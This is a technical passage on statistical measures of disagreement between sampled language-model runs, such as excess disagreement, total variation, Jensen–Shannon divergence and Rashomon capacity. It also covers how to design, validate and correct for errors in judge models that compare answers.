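Excess disagreement is therefore half the squared distance between the two distributions. For the 90/10 and 40/60 models, the between-model disagreement is 1 − (0.36 + 0.06) = 0.58. The within-model disagreements are 0.18 and 0.48, which average 0.33, so the excess is 0.58 − 0.33 = 0.25. The probabilities differ by 0.5 in each class, so half the squared distance is also (0.25 + 0.25)/2 = 0.25.

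The measure is 0 for two models that both give one answer 70% of the time and another 30% of the time. It is 0.0004 if one model splits 51/49 between the two answers and the other splits 49/51. If each model never varies its answer to a question, the measure is 0 when the two models agree and 1 when they differ, so its average over all pairs of runs is ordinary pairwise disagreement.

For sampled answers, the average excess disagreement over all pairs of runs equals the sample variance of each class's probability across the runs, summed over the classes. Ganesh and colleagues similarly express predictive multiplicity as the variance of a prediction across the Rashomon set. Applying their formula to class probabilities gives excess disagreement, except that the variance may be divided by either the number of runs or one less than that number.

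Excess disagreement can be small even when two models never give the same advice. If one model splits evenly between two classes and the other splits evenly between two different classes, between-model disagreement is 1 and within-model disagreement is 0.5 for each, so the excess is 0.5. If each model split evenly among ten classes, again with no overlap, the excess would be 0.1. Excess disagreement measures how much switching models adds to the variation that users already face, and switching can add little when each model's own answers vary widely.

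An analyst can calculate $B$, $W_p$ and $W_q$ from verdicts on pairs of answers, without forming classes, but the excess is then no longer guaranteed to be a squared distance. For example, the tolerant test accepts deadlines up to four days apart. If one model always gives 10 days and the other gives 7 or 14 with equal probability, every answer from the first matches every answer from the second, so $B$ is 0. The second model's own answers differ half the time, so the average within-model figure is 0.25 and the excess is −0.25. A negative value too large to be sampling error means that the sameness test is not producing consistent classes.

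### Separating within-model and between-model uncertainty

Research on uncertainty uses a similar subtraction. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, wanted to detect wrong answers that a model keeps repeating. Such a model looks certain if its answers are compared only with each other, so they also compared them with other models' answers. They call the variation within one model aleatoric uncertainty and the additional variation between models epistemic uncertainty, and they add the two to get total uncertainty.

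Their formulas use a similarity score between answers. If the score is 1 for answers in the same meaning class and 0 otherwise, the total equals $B$, the aleatoric part equals $W_p$, and the epistemic part equals $B - W_p$. The epistemic part is a one-sided version of excess disagreement, because it subtracts only the variation of the model under study. If that is the 90/10 model, the total of 0.58 splits into an aleatoric part of 0.18 and an epistemic part of 0.40. If it is the 40/60 model, the same total splits into 0.48 and 0.10. The average of the two epistemic parts is the excess disagreement of 0.25.

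The one-sided measure can be zero even when two models differ. A model that splits its answers 50/50 between two classes has an epistemic uncertainty of zero against any model that uses the same two classes, even one that always picks the first. According to the appendix, the measure is zero only when the models match, but the lemma that follows adds a condition that this example violates. The measure can also be negative. For example, a 60/40 model scores 0.40 − 0.48 = −0.08 against a model that always picks the first class. The two-sided version avoids both problems. Hamidieh and colleagues show that the two one-sided values add up to the square of the maximum mean discrepancy, a standard distance between distributions, so excess disagreement is half of that sum.

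The experiments used five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each from a different developer, and measured similarity with embeddings. Across ten pooled tasks, a random wrong answer had higher total uncertainty than a random right one 74.6% of the time, compared with 70.7% for aleatoric uncertainty. Among the 5% of answers with the least within-model variation, wrong answers had more epistemic uncertainty than right ones.

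On its own, however, epistemic uncertainty was sometimes a poor guide to errors. For Llama on NQ-open, a set of real search questions, it was higher for a wrong answer than for a right one only 39% of the time, which is worse than chance. Aleatoric uncertainty was higher for the wrong answer 81% of the time. This is probably because the model varied most on questions it got wrong, and the subtraction removes that variation. Excess disagreement involves the same subtraction, so it should not be read as a sign of error. Hamidieh and colleagues also found smaller gains on tasks with many valid answers, as is usually the case with advice.

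They chose models from different developers because near-identical models would make the uncertainty look too small. But when the aim is to measure the effect of a random seed, a small excess between runs of one recipe is a real finding about that recipe.

Entropy can also separate the two parts. Ganesh and colleagues compare multiplicity with uncertainty, and also express multiplicity as the entropy of the average prediction over the Rashomon set. For sampled text, this formula mixes the two parts, because two models that both split their answers 50/50 get the maximum of one bit even though they don't differ. Subtracting the average entropy of the individual models leaves the between-model part. For two models that split 90/10 and 40/60, the average distribution is 65/35, with an entropy of 0.93 bits. The models' own entropies average 0.72 bits, so 0.21 bits come from the difference between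 them.

### Total variation and Jensen–Shannon divergence

Those 0.21 bits are the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two models. With $H$ for entropy, its formula is

$$JS(p, q) = H\left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right) - \frac{H(p) + H(q)}{2}$$

Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 bit for distributions with no class in common. It stays finite because it compares each model's distribution with the average of the two. Kullback–Leibler divergence is awkward here because it is infinite whenever the second model gives zero probability to a class that the first model uses, and small samples often contain such zeros.

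Total variation distance is simpler:

$$TV(p, q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_c |p_c - q_c|$$

The total variation between 90/10 and 40/60 is 0.5, the smallest share of answers that would have to change to turn one model's distribution into the other's. If 100 tenants received advice in the first model's proportions, at least 50 of them would need different advice to match the second model's. Unlike excess disagreement, total variation equals 1 whenever two models never give the same answer, however much each model's own answers vary. Excess disagreement is at most the square of total variation, and the two are equal when there are only two classes.

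Jensen–Shannon divergence gives more weight to rare answers than total variation does. Total variation is 0.05 both for 50/50 against 55/45 and for 100/0 against 95/5. Jensen–Shannon divergence is about 0.002 bits for the first pair and 0.025 bits for the second, roughly 14 times as much. That may suit an analyst who worries that one run occasionally gives advice that another never gives. But few readers know what 0.025 bits means for a tenant. A total variation of 0.05 means that at least one answer in 20 must change, so total variation is the better default for reports.

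### Ambiguity and discrepancy with a threshold

Sampling models almost never have exactly the same distribution, so an analyst has to decide how large a difference counts as a conflict. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* applies such a threshold to changes in a single probability. Replacing that change with a distance $d$ between distributions extends the definitions to any number of meaning classes. With $h_0$ as the reference model, $S_\epsilon$ as the Rashomon set and $\tau$ as the threshold,

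$$\alpha_{\epsilon,\tau} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbb{1}\left[\max_{h \in S_\epsilon} d\big(p_h(\cdot \mid x_i),\, p_{h_0}(\cdot \mid x_i)\big) \ge \tau\right]$$

$$\delta_{\epsilon,\tau} = \max_{h \in S_\epsilon} \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbb{1}\left[d\big(p_h(\cdot \mid x_i),\, p_{h_0}(\cdot \mid x_i)\big) \ge \tau\right]$$

The first formula gives ambiguity and the second gives discrepancy, both by applying the published definitions directly. If $d$ is total variation and there are two classes, the distance equals the change in probability, so the results match the published ones. If each model always gives the same answer to a given input, the distance is 0 or 1, and any threshold above 0 and up to 1 gives the original measures of Marx and colleagues.

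The table shows an invented example with four prompts and two possible recommendations, a letter or a claim. Each percentage is the share of answers that recommend a letter.

| Prompt | Reference run | Run A | Run B | Largest total variation from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 40% | 85% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 51% | 49% | 45% | 0.06 |
| 3 | 70% | 75% | 20% | 0.50 |
| 4 | 95% | 90% | 60% | 0.35 |

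With a threshold of 0.3, at least one run conflicts with the reference on prompts 1, 3 and 4, so ambiguity is 3/4. Run A conflicts on one prompt and run B on two, so discrepancy is 1/2. Comparing most likely classes happens to give the same two numbers, but from different prompts. It counts prompt 2 as a conflict, although the runs hardly differ there, and does not count prompt 4, where run B recommends a claim eight times as often as the reference.

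Raising the threshold to 0.4 lowers ambiguity to 1/2 and discrepancy to 1/4. A report can show results for several thresholds, but the analyst should choose the main threshold before seeing the results. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* notes that the right value depends on the application.

The two versions of ambiguity can differ here, as they can with a tolerant sameness test. If the reference splits its answers 50/50 and two other runs split theirs 65/35 and 35/65, then at a threshold of 0.2 neither run conflicts with the reference, but the two runs conflict with each other.

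A threshold on the whole distribution can also miss differences in how often runs give a rare but serious answer. If one run never produces advice to double a patient's dose and another produces it 3% of the time, that difference alone would not exceed a threshold of 0.3. For classes like this, the viable prediction range from the same paper applies directly. It runs from the lowest to the highest probability that any run gives to the answer, which here is 0% to 3%.

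### Rashomon capacity over meaning classes

The formula for Rashomon capacity stays the same when meaning classes replace labels. The capacity then measures how much information one answer gives about which run produced it.

Suppose someone secretly picks the 90/10 model or the 40/60 model with equal probability and shows an observer one answer. If the answer recommends a claim, the chance that the 40/60 model wrote it rises from 50% to 0.6/(0.1 + 0.6), or 86%. If it recommends a letter, the chance that the 90/10 model wrote it rises to 69%. An observer who always guesses the more likely model is right 75% of the time. On average, the answer carries 0.214 bits of information about which model wrote it, which is the Jensen–Shannon divergence again.

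Capacity uses the weights that make an answer most informative about which model gave it. Here they are about 53% for the 90/10 model and 47% for the other, which raises the information slightly, to 0.215 bits. The capacity is therefore 2^0.215, or 1.16, on a scale from 1 (the models are identical) to 2 (the two models never give the same answer).

A capacity of 1.16 looks small for two models with a total variation of 0.5, a problem Hsu and Calmon warn about. They suggest that values above 1.1 can already be significant. The scale is even more compressed than their examples imply. They give a capacity of 1.3 for 50/50 against 10/90, but their formula gives 1.11. They also write that the capacity exceeds 1.8 when the probabilities differ by more than 0.7, but for 90/10 against 10/90, a difference of 0.8, the formula gives only 1.44.

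Capacity uses worst-case weights, so it does not depend on how common each behavior is among the runs. If nine of ten runs always recommend a letter and one always recommends a claim, the capacity is 2, the same as for an even split. The average excess disagreement over pairs is 0.2, since only nine of the 45 pairs differ. Adding runs can lower this average but never the capacity.

Capacity is also calculated for one prompt at a time, and its mean over many prompts can hide a few severe conflicts. Hsu and Calmon instead reported the means of the highest 1% and highest 5% of values, reasoning that each input represents a person.

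### What happens when classes merge

When every model gives one fixed answer, merging meaning classes cannot raise ambiguity, discrepancy or pairwise disagreement. When models sample their answers, merging can raise some measures but not others.

Merging classes cannot raise total variation. If two classes have probability differences $a$ and $b$, the merged class has the difference $a + b$, and $|a + b|$ is never larger than $|a| + |b|$. Jensen–Shannon divergence and Rashomon capacity cannot rise either, because they measure how much information an answer gives about its source, and merging classes cannot add information. Ambiguity and discrepancy with a fixed threshold therefore cannot rise if the distance is total variation or Jensen–Shannon divergence.

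Merging classes can raise excess disagreement, because the measure squares the differences between the models' shares in each class. Suppose one model splits its answers 40/30/30 over three classes and another splits them 30/20/50. The differences are +0.1, +0.1 and −0.2, so the excess is half of 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.04, or 0.03. Merging the first two classes gives 70/30 and 50/50, with differences of +0.2 and −0.2 and an excess of 0.04. Raw disagreement between the models falls from 0.67 to 0.50, but the average disagreement within each model falls slightly more, from 0.64 to 0.46, so the excess grows. Total variation is 0.2 before and after the merge.

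Merging classes can also raise ambiguity based on most likely classes. Suppose the reference run recommends a claim in 45% of its answers, a letter with a deadline in 30% and a letter without one in 25%. Another run gives 55%, 25% and 20%. A claim is the most likely class for both runs, so there is no conflict. If the analyst merges the two kinds of letter, the reference run recommends a letter 55% of the time and the other run still recommends a claim 55% of the time, so the prompt counts as a full conflict. The earlier proof does not apply because merging has changed the reference run's most likely class.

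An analyst who reports excess disagreement for a finer and a coarser grouping should therefore not treat either number as a bound on the other, although total variation does provide such a bound.

### Comparing next-token probabilities

Some researchers avoid meaning classes altogether and compare the probabilities that two runs give to the next token of the same text. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, define the convergence of runs with different seeds as the negative of their expected Kullback–Leibler divergence:

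$$\mathrm{conv}(s_{<t}) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta, \theta'}\, D_{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid s_{<t})\,\|\,p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid s_{<t})\big)$$

Here $s_{<t}$ is the text so far, and $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the weights of two runs. A value of zero means the runs make identical predictions. The researchers measured this for Pythia, a family of open models whose developers released checkpoints from throughout training. They used five pretraining seeds for each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, and evaluated the models on 4,662 tokens of English text.

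The runs barely changed until about step 16, then became much more similar until about step 256 as they learned how common each token is. They diverged sharply until about step 2,000 as they began to use context. After that, the larger models slowly converged again, but the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. Loss fell almost throughout, even while the runs were diverging, so a steadily falling loss is no evidence that runs are converging on the same predictions.

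Convergence also depended on the kind of word. Runs agreed well on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of", but less well on nouns, verbs and adjectives. They were further apart on rare tokens at the end of training than at the beginning. In advice, the word that determines what the reader does may be a rare one, such as the name of a drug or a legal procedure.

However, the runs were not all equally good. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) compared nine seeds of the 410-million-parameter model and found that seeds 3 and 4 were much further from the others. Both had sudden jumps in loss during training and were outliers in performance. Fehlauer and colleagues included seed 3, which appears in four of the ten pairs among their five seeds, so part of the divergence they found at that size may come from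 a worse model. Measuring multiplicity would require removing such runs first. Fehlauer and colleagues also studied small models pretrained from scratch, not fine-tuned models.

Per-token divergence requires no judge or sampling, but it needs access to the models' probabilities and a shared tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. Runs fine-tuned from one base model normally share a tokenizer. The main drawback is that differences between tokens do not correspond to differences in meaning. Two runs that prefer "ask for" and "request" diverge but give the same advice, while a small difference in the probability of "not" can reverse the advice. The standard calculation also gives both runs the same existing text, so it misses how an early difference makes the rest of their own answers differ.

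Calculating the divergence along answers that one of the runs generates would partly solve this. The expected per-token divergences then add up to the divergence between whole answers, which is at least as large as the divergence between meaning classes. But this upper limit is loose. An average of 0.01 nats per token (nats are units based on natural logarithms) adds up to 1 nat over 100 tokens, which guarantees only that total variation is at most 0.71. An extremely low per-token divergence can show that two runs are nearly identical, but a higher value does not show whether they give different advice.

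### Which measure answers which question

| Measure | Question it answers | Origin | Can merging classes raise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw disagreement | How often do two users get different answers, one from each run? | Hamidieh and colleagues' total uncertainty, applied to meaning classes | No |
| Excess disagreement | How much disagreement does switching runs add to resampling? | Direct construction, equal to half the squared maximum mean discrepancy | Yes |
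| Total variation | What is the smallest share of answers that must change if one run replaces another? | Standard distance, applied to meaning classes | No |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | How much does an answer reveal about which of two equally likely runs wrote it? | Standard divergence, applied to meaning classes | No |
| Ambiguity with a threshold | On what share of prompts does at least one run differ enough from the reference? | Direct application of *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* | No, with total variation or Jensen–Shannon divergence |
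| Discrepancy with a threshold | What is the largest share of prompts on which any single run differs enough from the reference? | Direct application of the same paper | No, with total variation or Jensen–Shannon divergence |
| Viable prediction range | How rare or common can one particular answer be, depending on the run? | Direct application of the same paper | Yes, the range can widen |
| Rashomon capacity | How much can an answer reveal about its run, under the most revealing weights? | Hsu and Calmon's formula, applied to meaning classes | No |
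| Ambiguity of most likely classes | On what share of prompts does at least one run have a different most likely answer from the reference? | Marx and colleagues' formula, applied to meaning classes | Yes |
| Per-token divergence | How differently do two runs predict the next token of the same text? | Fehlauer and colleagues | Does not use classes |

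## Using a judge model to compare answers

Almost all of these measures require deciding which answers mean the same thing. If ten runs each answer 500 prompts once, there are 22,500 pairs of answers to compare. Few teams can pay people to read that many, so analysts usually use a judge model. Judge models make mistakes, and some measures of multiplicity greatly magnify them.

### Three ways to ask the judge

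The most direct design asks for a verdict on each pair. The analyst takes two answers to the same prompt, removes anything that identifies the runs, puts the answers in random order and sends them to the judge with the original question and an instruction. For the tenant whose landlord has kept the deposit, the instruction could read:

> Compare the main step that each answer recommends. Reply SAME if a tenant who followed either answer would take the same main step, and DIFFERENT if not. Ignore wording, length and tone. Reply UNCLEAR if either answer recommends no main step.

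The instruction tells the judge model to count two answers as the same if they recommend the same action, so an analyst who wants a different test has to rewrite the instruction. A program uses the judge's verdicts as the conflict indicators in the formulas.

With fixed categories, the judge reads one answer at a time and a program compares the labels. The analyst writes the categories before looking at any results:

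> Choose the category that describes the main step this answer recommends: (a) send a written request, (b) file a claim, (c) do nothing, (d) another step, (e) no clear recommendation. If the answer recommends several steps, choose the one the tenant should take first. Reply with the letter only.

Labeling ten answers this way takes ten requests, whereas judging all 45 pairs in both orders takes 90. Sharing a label is also transitive, which pairwise verdicts may not be.

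Free listing suits an analyst who does not yet know how the answers differ. The judge reads two answers and describes the differences:

> List every difference between these answers that could change what the tenant does or what happens to the tenant. Write one difference per line and state what each answer recommends on that point. Leave out differences in wording. If the list is empty, write NONE.

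The analyst collects these lists for a sample of prompts and groups the differences by subject, such as the deadline or whether to go to court. The analyst can ask the judge to propose the groups in a second request, but should read them and drop any that would not matter to the tenant. The remaining groups become fixed categories, which the judge applies to answers to new prompts. The lists are a poor measure of disagreement because asking the judge for differences makes it more likely to report some.

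Fixed categories work only if their definitions settle the borderline cases. For content moderation, Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, compared one-paragraph definitions with long documents they wrote for each category. The documents contain required elements, decision steps, rulings on borderline cases and worked examples, and the harassment document runs to over 300 lines. Six language models labelled real chatbot conversations using each type of definition. With the paragraph, the models disagreed with a reference model on 2 to 66 conversations per 1,000, depending on the model and category. With the long document, the stronger models disagreed on fewer than 3 per 1,000, but the rate was about ten times higher for the smallest version of GPT-5.4.

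Three models given the long document also agreed with each other more often than three people given the same document. For non-violent crime, the people's labels were not unanimous on 301 of every 1,000 conversations, compared with 84 for the models. Some of the human disagreement came from people who picked a single category when several applied. Agreement among models does not prove that they are right, since they may all make the same mistake. Disagreement is more informative, and Berlin and Swanda use it to find gaps in a definition. They trace each disagreement to the passage that caused it, add a ruling, and test the new version. An analyst can improve a judge instruction in the same way, as long as they measure multiplicity on different prompts.

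### Checking the judge's verdicts

A judge's verdict should not depend on the order of the answers. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested for this effect with judges that picked the better of two answers. On LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately difficult comparisons, swapping the answers changed 32% of the verdicts from Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, and 14.7% of those from the much stronger MiniMax-M2.7. Order may matter less when the judge does not have to pick a winner, but the analyst has to run both orders to check.

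One way to combine the two orders is to count a pair as different only if both verdicts are "different". The false-different rate is the share of same-meaning pairs that the judge labels different, and the true-different rate is the share of different-meaning pairs that it labels different. If errors in the two orders were independent, this rule would cut a false-different rate of 5% to 0.25%, but would also cut a true-different rate of 90% to 81%. Errors in the two orders tend to occur on the same pairs, so both reductions would usually be smaller.

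Asking a judge to compare the same answers several times shows how stable its verdict is but does little to make it more accurate, because the judge tends to repeat its errors. Yang and colleagues sampled several votes from the same judge and estimated how strongly the errors were correlated, where 0 means that they are independent and 1 that all the votes are wrong together. On LLMBar the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax judges. Going from one vote to five raised the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Juries of different models also gained less accuracy than they would have if their errors were independent.

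The judge's input should not identify which model wrote an answer. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that judges favour text from their own model family and answers attached to recognisable names. Removing run numbers and signatures hides the names but not a family's writing style, so it is safer to use a judge from a different developer than the models being compared.

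The analyst should also mix in pairs whose correct verdict is known. Exact copies are the easiest to produce, but they are too easy a test. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) asked judges to choose the better of two answers or declare a tie. In their main study, two judges never preferred one of two identical answers in 102 attempts under either of two instructions. In an earlier experiment, three open models also declared ties on all identical answers that contained text, although one always picked a winner when both answers were blank. But when the answers were worded differently and met the same number of requirements, these models picked a winner in 26% to 100% of calls. The worst, Llama-3.1-8B, chose the answer in the same position both times for 58 of the 60 pairs. These tests measured preferences, so the rates may not carry over to same-or-different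 verdicts, but they do suggest using paraphrases that people have checked for the pairs a judge should call the same.

Testing a judge on pairs known to differ is just as necessary, because a judge that calls every pair the same will pass every test on pairs known to be the same. Usami and colleagues found that a stricter instruction cut one judge's false preferences from 26% to zero, but when the quality gap was small, it also cut how often the judge identified the better answer from 94% to 50%.

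Small edits that change the meaning are the hardest test for a judge model. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested seven judges in four subject areas on harmless edits and meaningful ones, with people deciding which edits changed the meaning. The judges scored 0.945 for keeping a verdict after a harmless edit and 0.319 for changing it after a meaningful one. They mostly noticed when an edit made a claim broader, but largely missed edits that made a claim more definite. In medical advice, such an edit could change "you could see a doctor" to "you must see a doctor". The known-different pairs should therefore include changes of this kind, along with altered doses, altered deadlines and an added "not".

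### Comparing the judge with people

Constructed pairs show which mistakes a judge can make. To learn how often it makes them, the analyst needs human labels on a random sample of the pairs in the study. Each pair needs more than one label, because on some pairs either verdict is defensible. One tenant might regard "write to your landlord" and "write to your landlord and mention the small claims court" as the same advice, and another might not.

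Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, show how the usual procedure hides cases where more than one verdict is reasonable. Raters normally have to choose one option even if they find two reasonable, and the analyst then reduces their choices to a single correct label. Suppose either verdict is reasonable on 20 of 100 pairs. If raters tend to say "same" on those pairs and the judge tends to say "different", their agreement can drop to 80% even though all the judge's verdicts are defensible. Guerdan and colleagues recommend letting raters select every option they consider reasonable. They tested five commercial models as judges of the toxicity of online comments. The judge selected by the usual procedure performed 34% worse than the one selected by a procedure that allowed for several reasonable ratings.

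For same-or-different verdicts, raters could mark each pair of answers "same", "different" or both. The analyst can then calculate the judge's error rates from the pairs that raters gave only one label, and report the share of pairs that they gave both. If that share is large, the test needs a clearer definition of "same".

Agreement with people is not enough to show that a judge measures the right thing. A measurement is reliable if it gives consistent results and valid if it captures what it is supposed to. Chehbouni and colleagues argue that research on judges has concentrated on reliability, and that studies of validity mostly check whether a judge's scores correlate with human ones. Such checks inherit any flaws in the human labels and assume that the people and the judge answered the same question, which is often untrue. SummEval, a common test for judges, contains human ratings of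 how fluent summaries are. Three later papers used it to test judges. One gave the judge the original definition of fluency, one wrote its own, and one gave none. All three also changed the rating procedure.

*A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes an attempt to count false claims in a system of cooperating models. The judge flagged any statement incompatible with the facts, including reports of another model's mistake. A better judge would not have fixed the error, which recurred when the labels of three capable judges were scored the same way. A similar problem could arise for the tenant. A judge asked whether "send a letter" and "file a claim" contradict each other could correctly answer no, because the tenant can do both, even though the two answers recommend different first steps.

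### How judge errors distort the measures

Suppose ten models always give answers with the same meaning, though in different words. All measures of multiplicity should then be zero. If the judge has a false-different rate $f$ of 5% and its errors are independent, a prompt escapes being counted as a conflict only if the judge gets every comparison right. With $K$ models, there are $K-1$ comparisons against the reference model and $K(K-1)/2$ among all pairs, so the expected ambiguity is

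$$1-(1-f)^{K-1} \qquad \text{or} \qquad 1-(1-f)^{K(K-1)/2}$$

The table shows the results for ten models and 500 prompts.

| Measure | True value | Expected measured value |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise disagreement | 0% | 5% |
| Discrepancy | 0% | about 6.4% |
| Ambiguity against the reference model | 0% | 37% |
| Ambiguity between any two models | 0% | 90% |

Discrepancy rises only slightly above 5% because it averages each rival's errors over all the prompts, whereas ambiguity counts a prompt as a conflict after a single false verdict.

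In practice, the judge's errors are unlikely to be fully independent. If the reference model phrases one answer oddly, the judge may mark it as different from all nine others. If errors always came in such groups, ambiguity against the reference model would be 5% instead of 37%. An analyst who doesn't know how the errors are grouped can't tell how much of the measured ambiguity comes from the judge.

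Sorting answers into fixed categories reduces the effect of judge errors when a conflict between any two models counts as ambiguity. If the judge mislabels each answer independently with probability 5%, all ten labels are correct with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Expected ambiguity is then about 40% under both definitions, compared with 90% for pairwise verdicts.

### Correcting an average

Average disagreement can be corrected if the error rates are known. Let $d$ be the true share of pairs that differ in meaning, $t$ the true-different rate and $f$ the false-different rate. The judge calls a pair different either because it recognises a real difference or because it is wrong about a pair with the same meaning, so the measured rate is

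$$m = d\,t + (1-d)f$$

Solving for $d$ gives

$$d = \frac{m-f}{t-f}$$

If the judge labels 20% of all pairs different, including 5% of the pairs that truly match and 90% of the pairs that truly differ, the corrected disagreement is (0.20 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or 17.6%. The correction can also raise the estimate. If the judge detected only 32% of real differences and the other two rates stayed the same, the corrected disagreement would be about 56%.

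Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use this formula for judges that grade answers as right or wrong. It goes back to Rogan and Gladen's 1978 work on estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. Lee and colleagues also show how to include the uncertainty in the error rates, which more judging cannot remove. If people have labelled 200 pairs with the same meaning and 200 with different meanings, the paper's variance formula gives the corrected 17.6% a 95% confidence interval of about three percentage points either way, even with unlimited judged pairs. The false-different rate accounts for 92% of the variance here, so it makes sense to label more same-meaning pairs. Lee and colleagues recommend a small pilot sample to decide how to divide the labels.

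The denominator $t-f$ is a standard measure of a test's quality called Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. It was 0.85 in the example above. A low J magnifies any mistake in the assumed error rates. The formula assumes that these rates are the same for every model being compared, but they can differ. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) used Mistral Large to grade answers to biology questions, and J was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, using the same error rates for both models produced a confident estimate that ranked them in the wrong order.

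Runs of one recipe probably resemble each other more than models from different developers do. But if one run produces much longer answers than the others, the judge may wrongly label its answers as different more often. The analyst should check for this by estimating the judge's error rates separately for that run.

Excess disagreement is the disagreement between models minus the disagreement within each model. If the judge's error rates are the same for pairs of answers from different models and from the same model, the false-different rate cancels and the measured excess is $(t-f)$ times the true excess. With the rates above, a true excess of 0.25 would be measured as about 0.21. However, the error rates may differ if answers from two models vary more in wording than answers from one model. A false-different rate of 7% between models and 5% within them would create an excess of 0.02 where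 none exists.

### Why the correction fails for ambiguity

For the ten models whose answers have the same meaning, the formula changes the measured ambiguity from 37% to (0.37 − 0.05)/0.85, or about 38%, which is slightly further from the true value of zero.

The formula works for an average because each false verdict adds the same amount to the total. With a maximum, the first false verdict flags the whole prompt as a conflict, and any further ones change nothing. Replacing 5% with 37%, the false-conflict rate for a whole prompt, would fix this example only if the errors are independent. The chance of detecting a real conflict also depends on how many rivals disagree with the reference. If one of the nine rivals disagrees, the judge flags the prompt about 93% of the time, and if five disagree, it does so almost every time. To correct for this, the analyst would need to know how many models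 truly conflict on each prompt, which the judge was meant to measure.

Discrepancy is easier to correct. The analyst can adjust each rival's disagreement rate with the reference model for the judge's errors, then take the maximum. In the example, this lowers the result from 6.4% to about 1.7%. The remainder comes from choosing the rival whose rate was inflated most by chance errors, and it shrinks as the number of prompts grows.

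For ambiguity, a better remedy is to have people check the prompts that the judge flags. One confirmed conflict is enough to count a prompt as ambiguous, so the checker can stop there. In the example, this means reading answers to about 185 of the 500 prompts. Checking removes false conflicts but does not find conflicts the judge missed, so people should also read answers to a random sample of the unflagged prompts.

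Sampling several answers per prompt also helps when the judge uses fixed categories. If two runs produce the same answers equally often, and the judge labels each answer without knowing which run it came from, both runs will get each label equally often even if the judge makes mistakes. With enough samples, judge errors therefore cannot create a conflict between identical runs, but they can still create one between runs that give the same advice in different styles.

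### Several equally good judges

Even a judge that passes every check is one choice among several. If two judges agree with human labels about equally often but disagree on particular pairs, the choice between them is a case of predictive multiplicity too. The definition of a Rashomon set carries over directly. Let $a(j)$ be the rate at which judge $j$ agrees with human labels and $a^\star$ the rate of the best judge. The set of equally good judges at tolerance $\eta$ is

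$$\mathcal{J}_\eta = \{j : a^\star - a(j) \le \eta\}$$

With 200 labelled pairs, an agreement rate of 90% has a confidence interval of about plus or minus four points. A tolerance much below four points would therefore separate judges whose measured difference could be due to sampling error.

Verdicts can vary a great deal between judge models. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) gave five open models 56 rules adapted from the principles Anthropic published for its Claude models. Each model judged whether the responses in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. On 20 rules, at least one judge's verdict differed from the others in more than half of the conversations, and on two of those rules this happened in more than 85%. One of the two requires a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's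 benefit", which is hard to apply to ordinary requests such as help with a spreadsheet.

The share without consensus is a form of ambiguity, so it overstates how often two judges disagree. When five judges split four to one, four of the ten pairs disagree, and when they split three to two, six do. If every verdict is yes or no, a lack of consensus in 50% of conversations means that two randomly chosen judges disagree in 20% to 30% of all conversations. He and colleagues also did not select the judges for equal agreement with people, so some of the disagreement may come from worse judges.

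The researchers then tested whether telling the judges how to read a rule would make them agree more. They wrote 12 interpretive strategies based on principles that courts use to read statutes. One is to read the text narrowly, for example, and another is to read it broadly, in line with its purpose. They compared each strategy with no guidance on 5,000 conversations, using the five rules that had caused the most disagreement. For all five rules, giving no guidance led to the most disagreement or close to it. Many strategies reduced disagreement about a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit.

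Rewriting the rules had a larger effect, though this test used one judge with the 12 strategies instead of five judges. When one rule required responses to discourage and oppose torture and cruelty, disagreement averaged 0.265 on a scale where an even split scores 1. It fell to 0.027 when the rule only prohibited promoting or condoning them. A cake recipe clearly satisfies the second version but arguably fails the first, since it does nothing to oppose torture, although most of the people who compared the two versions saw no substantial change in meaning. Disagreement may have fallen because the new rule was easier to satisfy. Editing a judge instruction until the judges agree carries the same risk of changing what is measured.

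### Reporting results from several judges

The analyst should perform the whole measurement once with each judge. If one judge labelled one run's answers and a second judge labelled another's, the measurement would count disagreement between judges as disagreement between models. In this invented example, three judges assess the same runs on 100 prompts.

| Who finds a conflict | Number of prompts |
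|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 22 |
| Judge 2 | 25 |
| Judge 3 | 31 |
| All three judges | 15 |
| At least one judge | 40 |

The report should give ambiguity as 22% to 31%, depending on the judge. The best-supported conflicts are those on the 15 prompts where every judge finds one, although judges can share errors. The figure of 40 should not be the headline result, because it counts a prompt if any judge finds a conflict for any model, so adding judges can raise it but never lower it. A majority vote would give one number but hide the range across judges.

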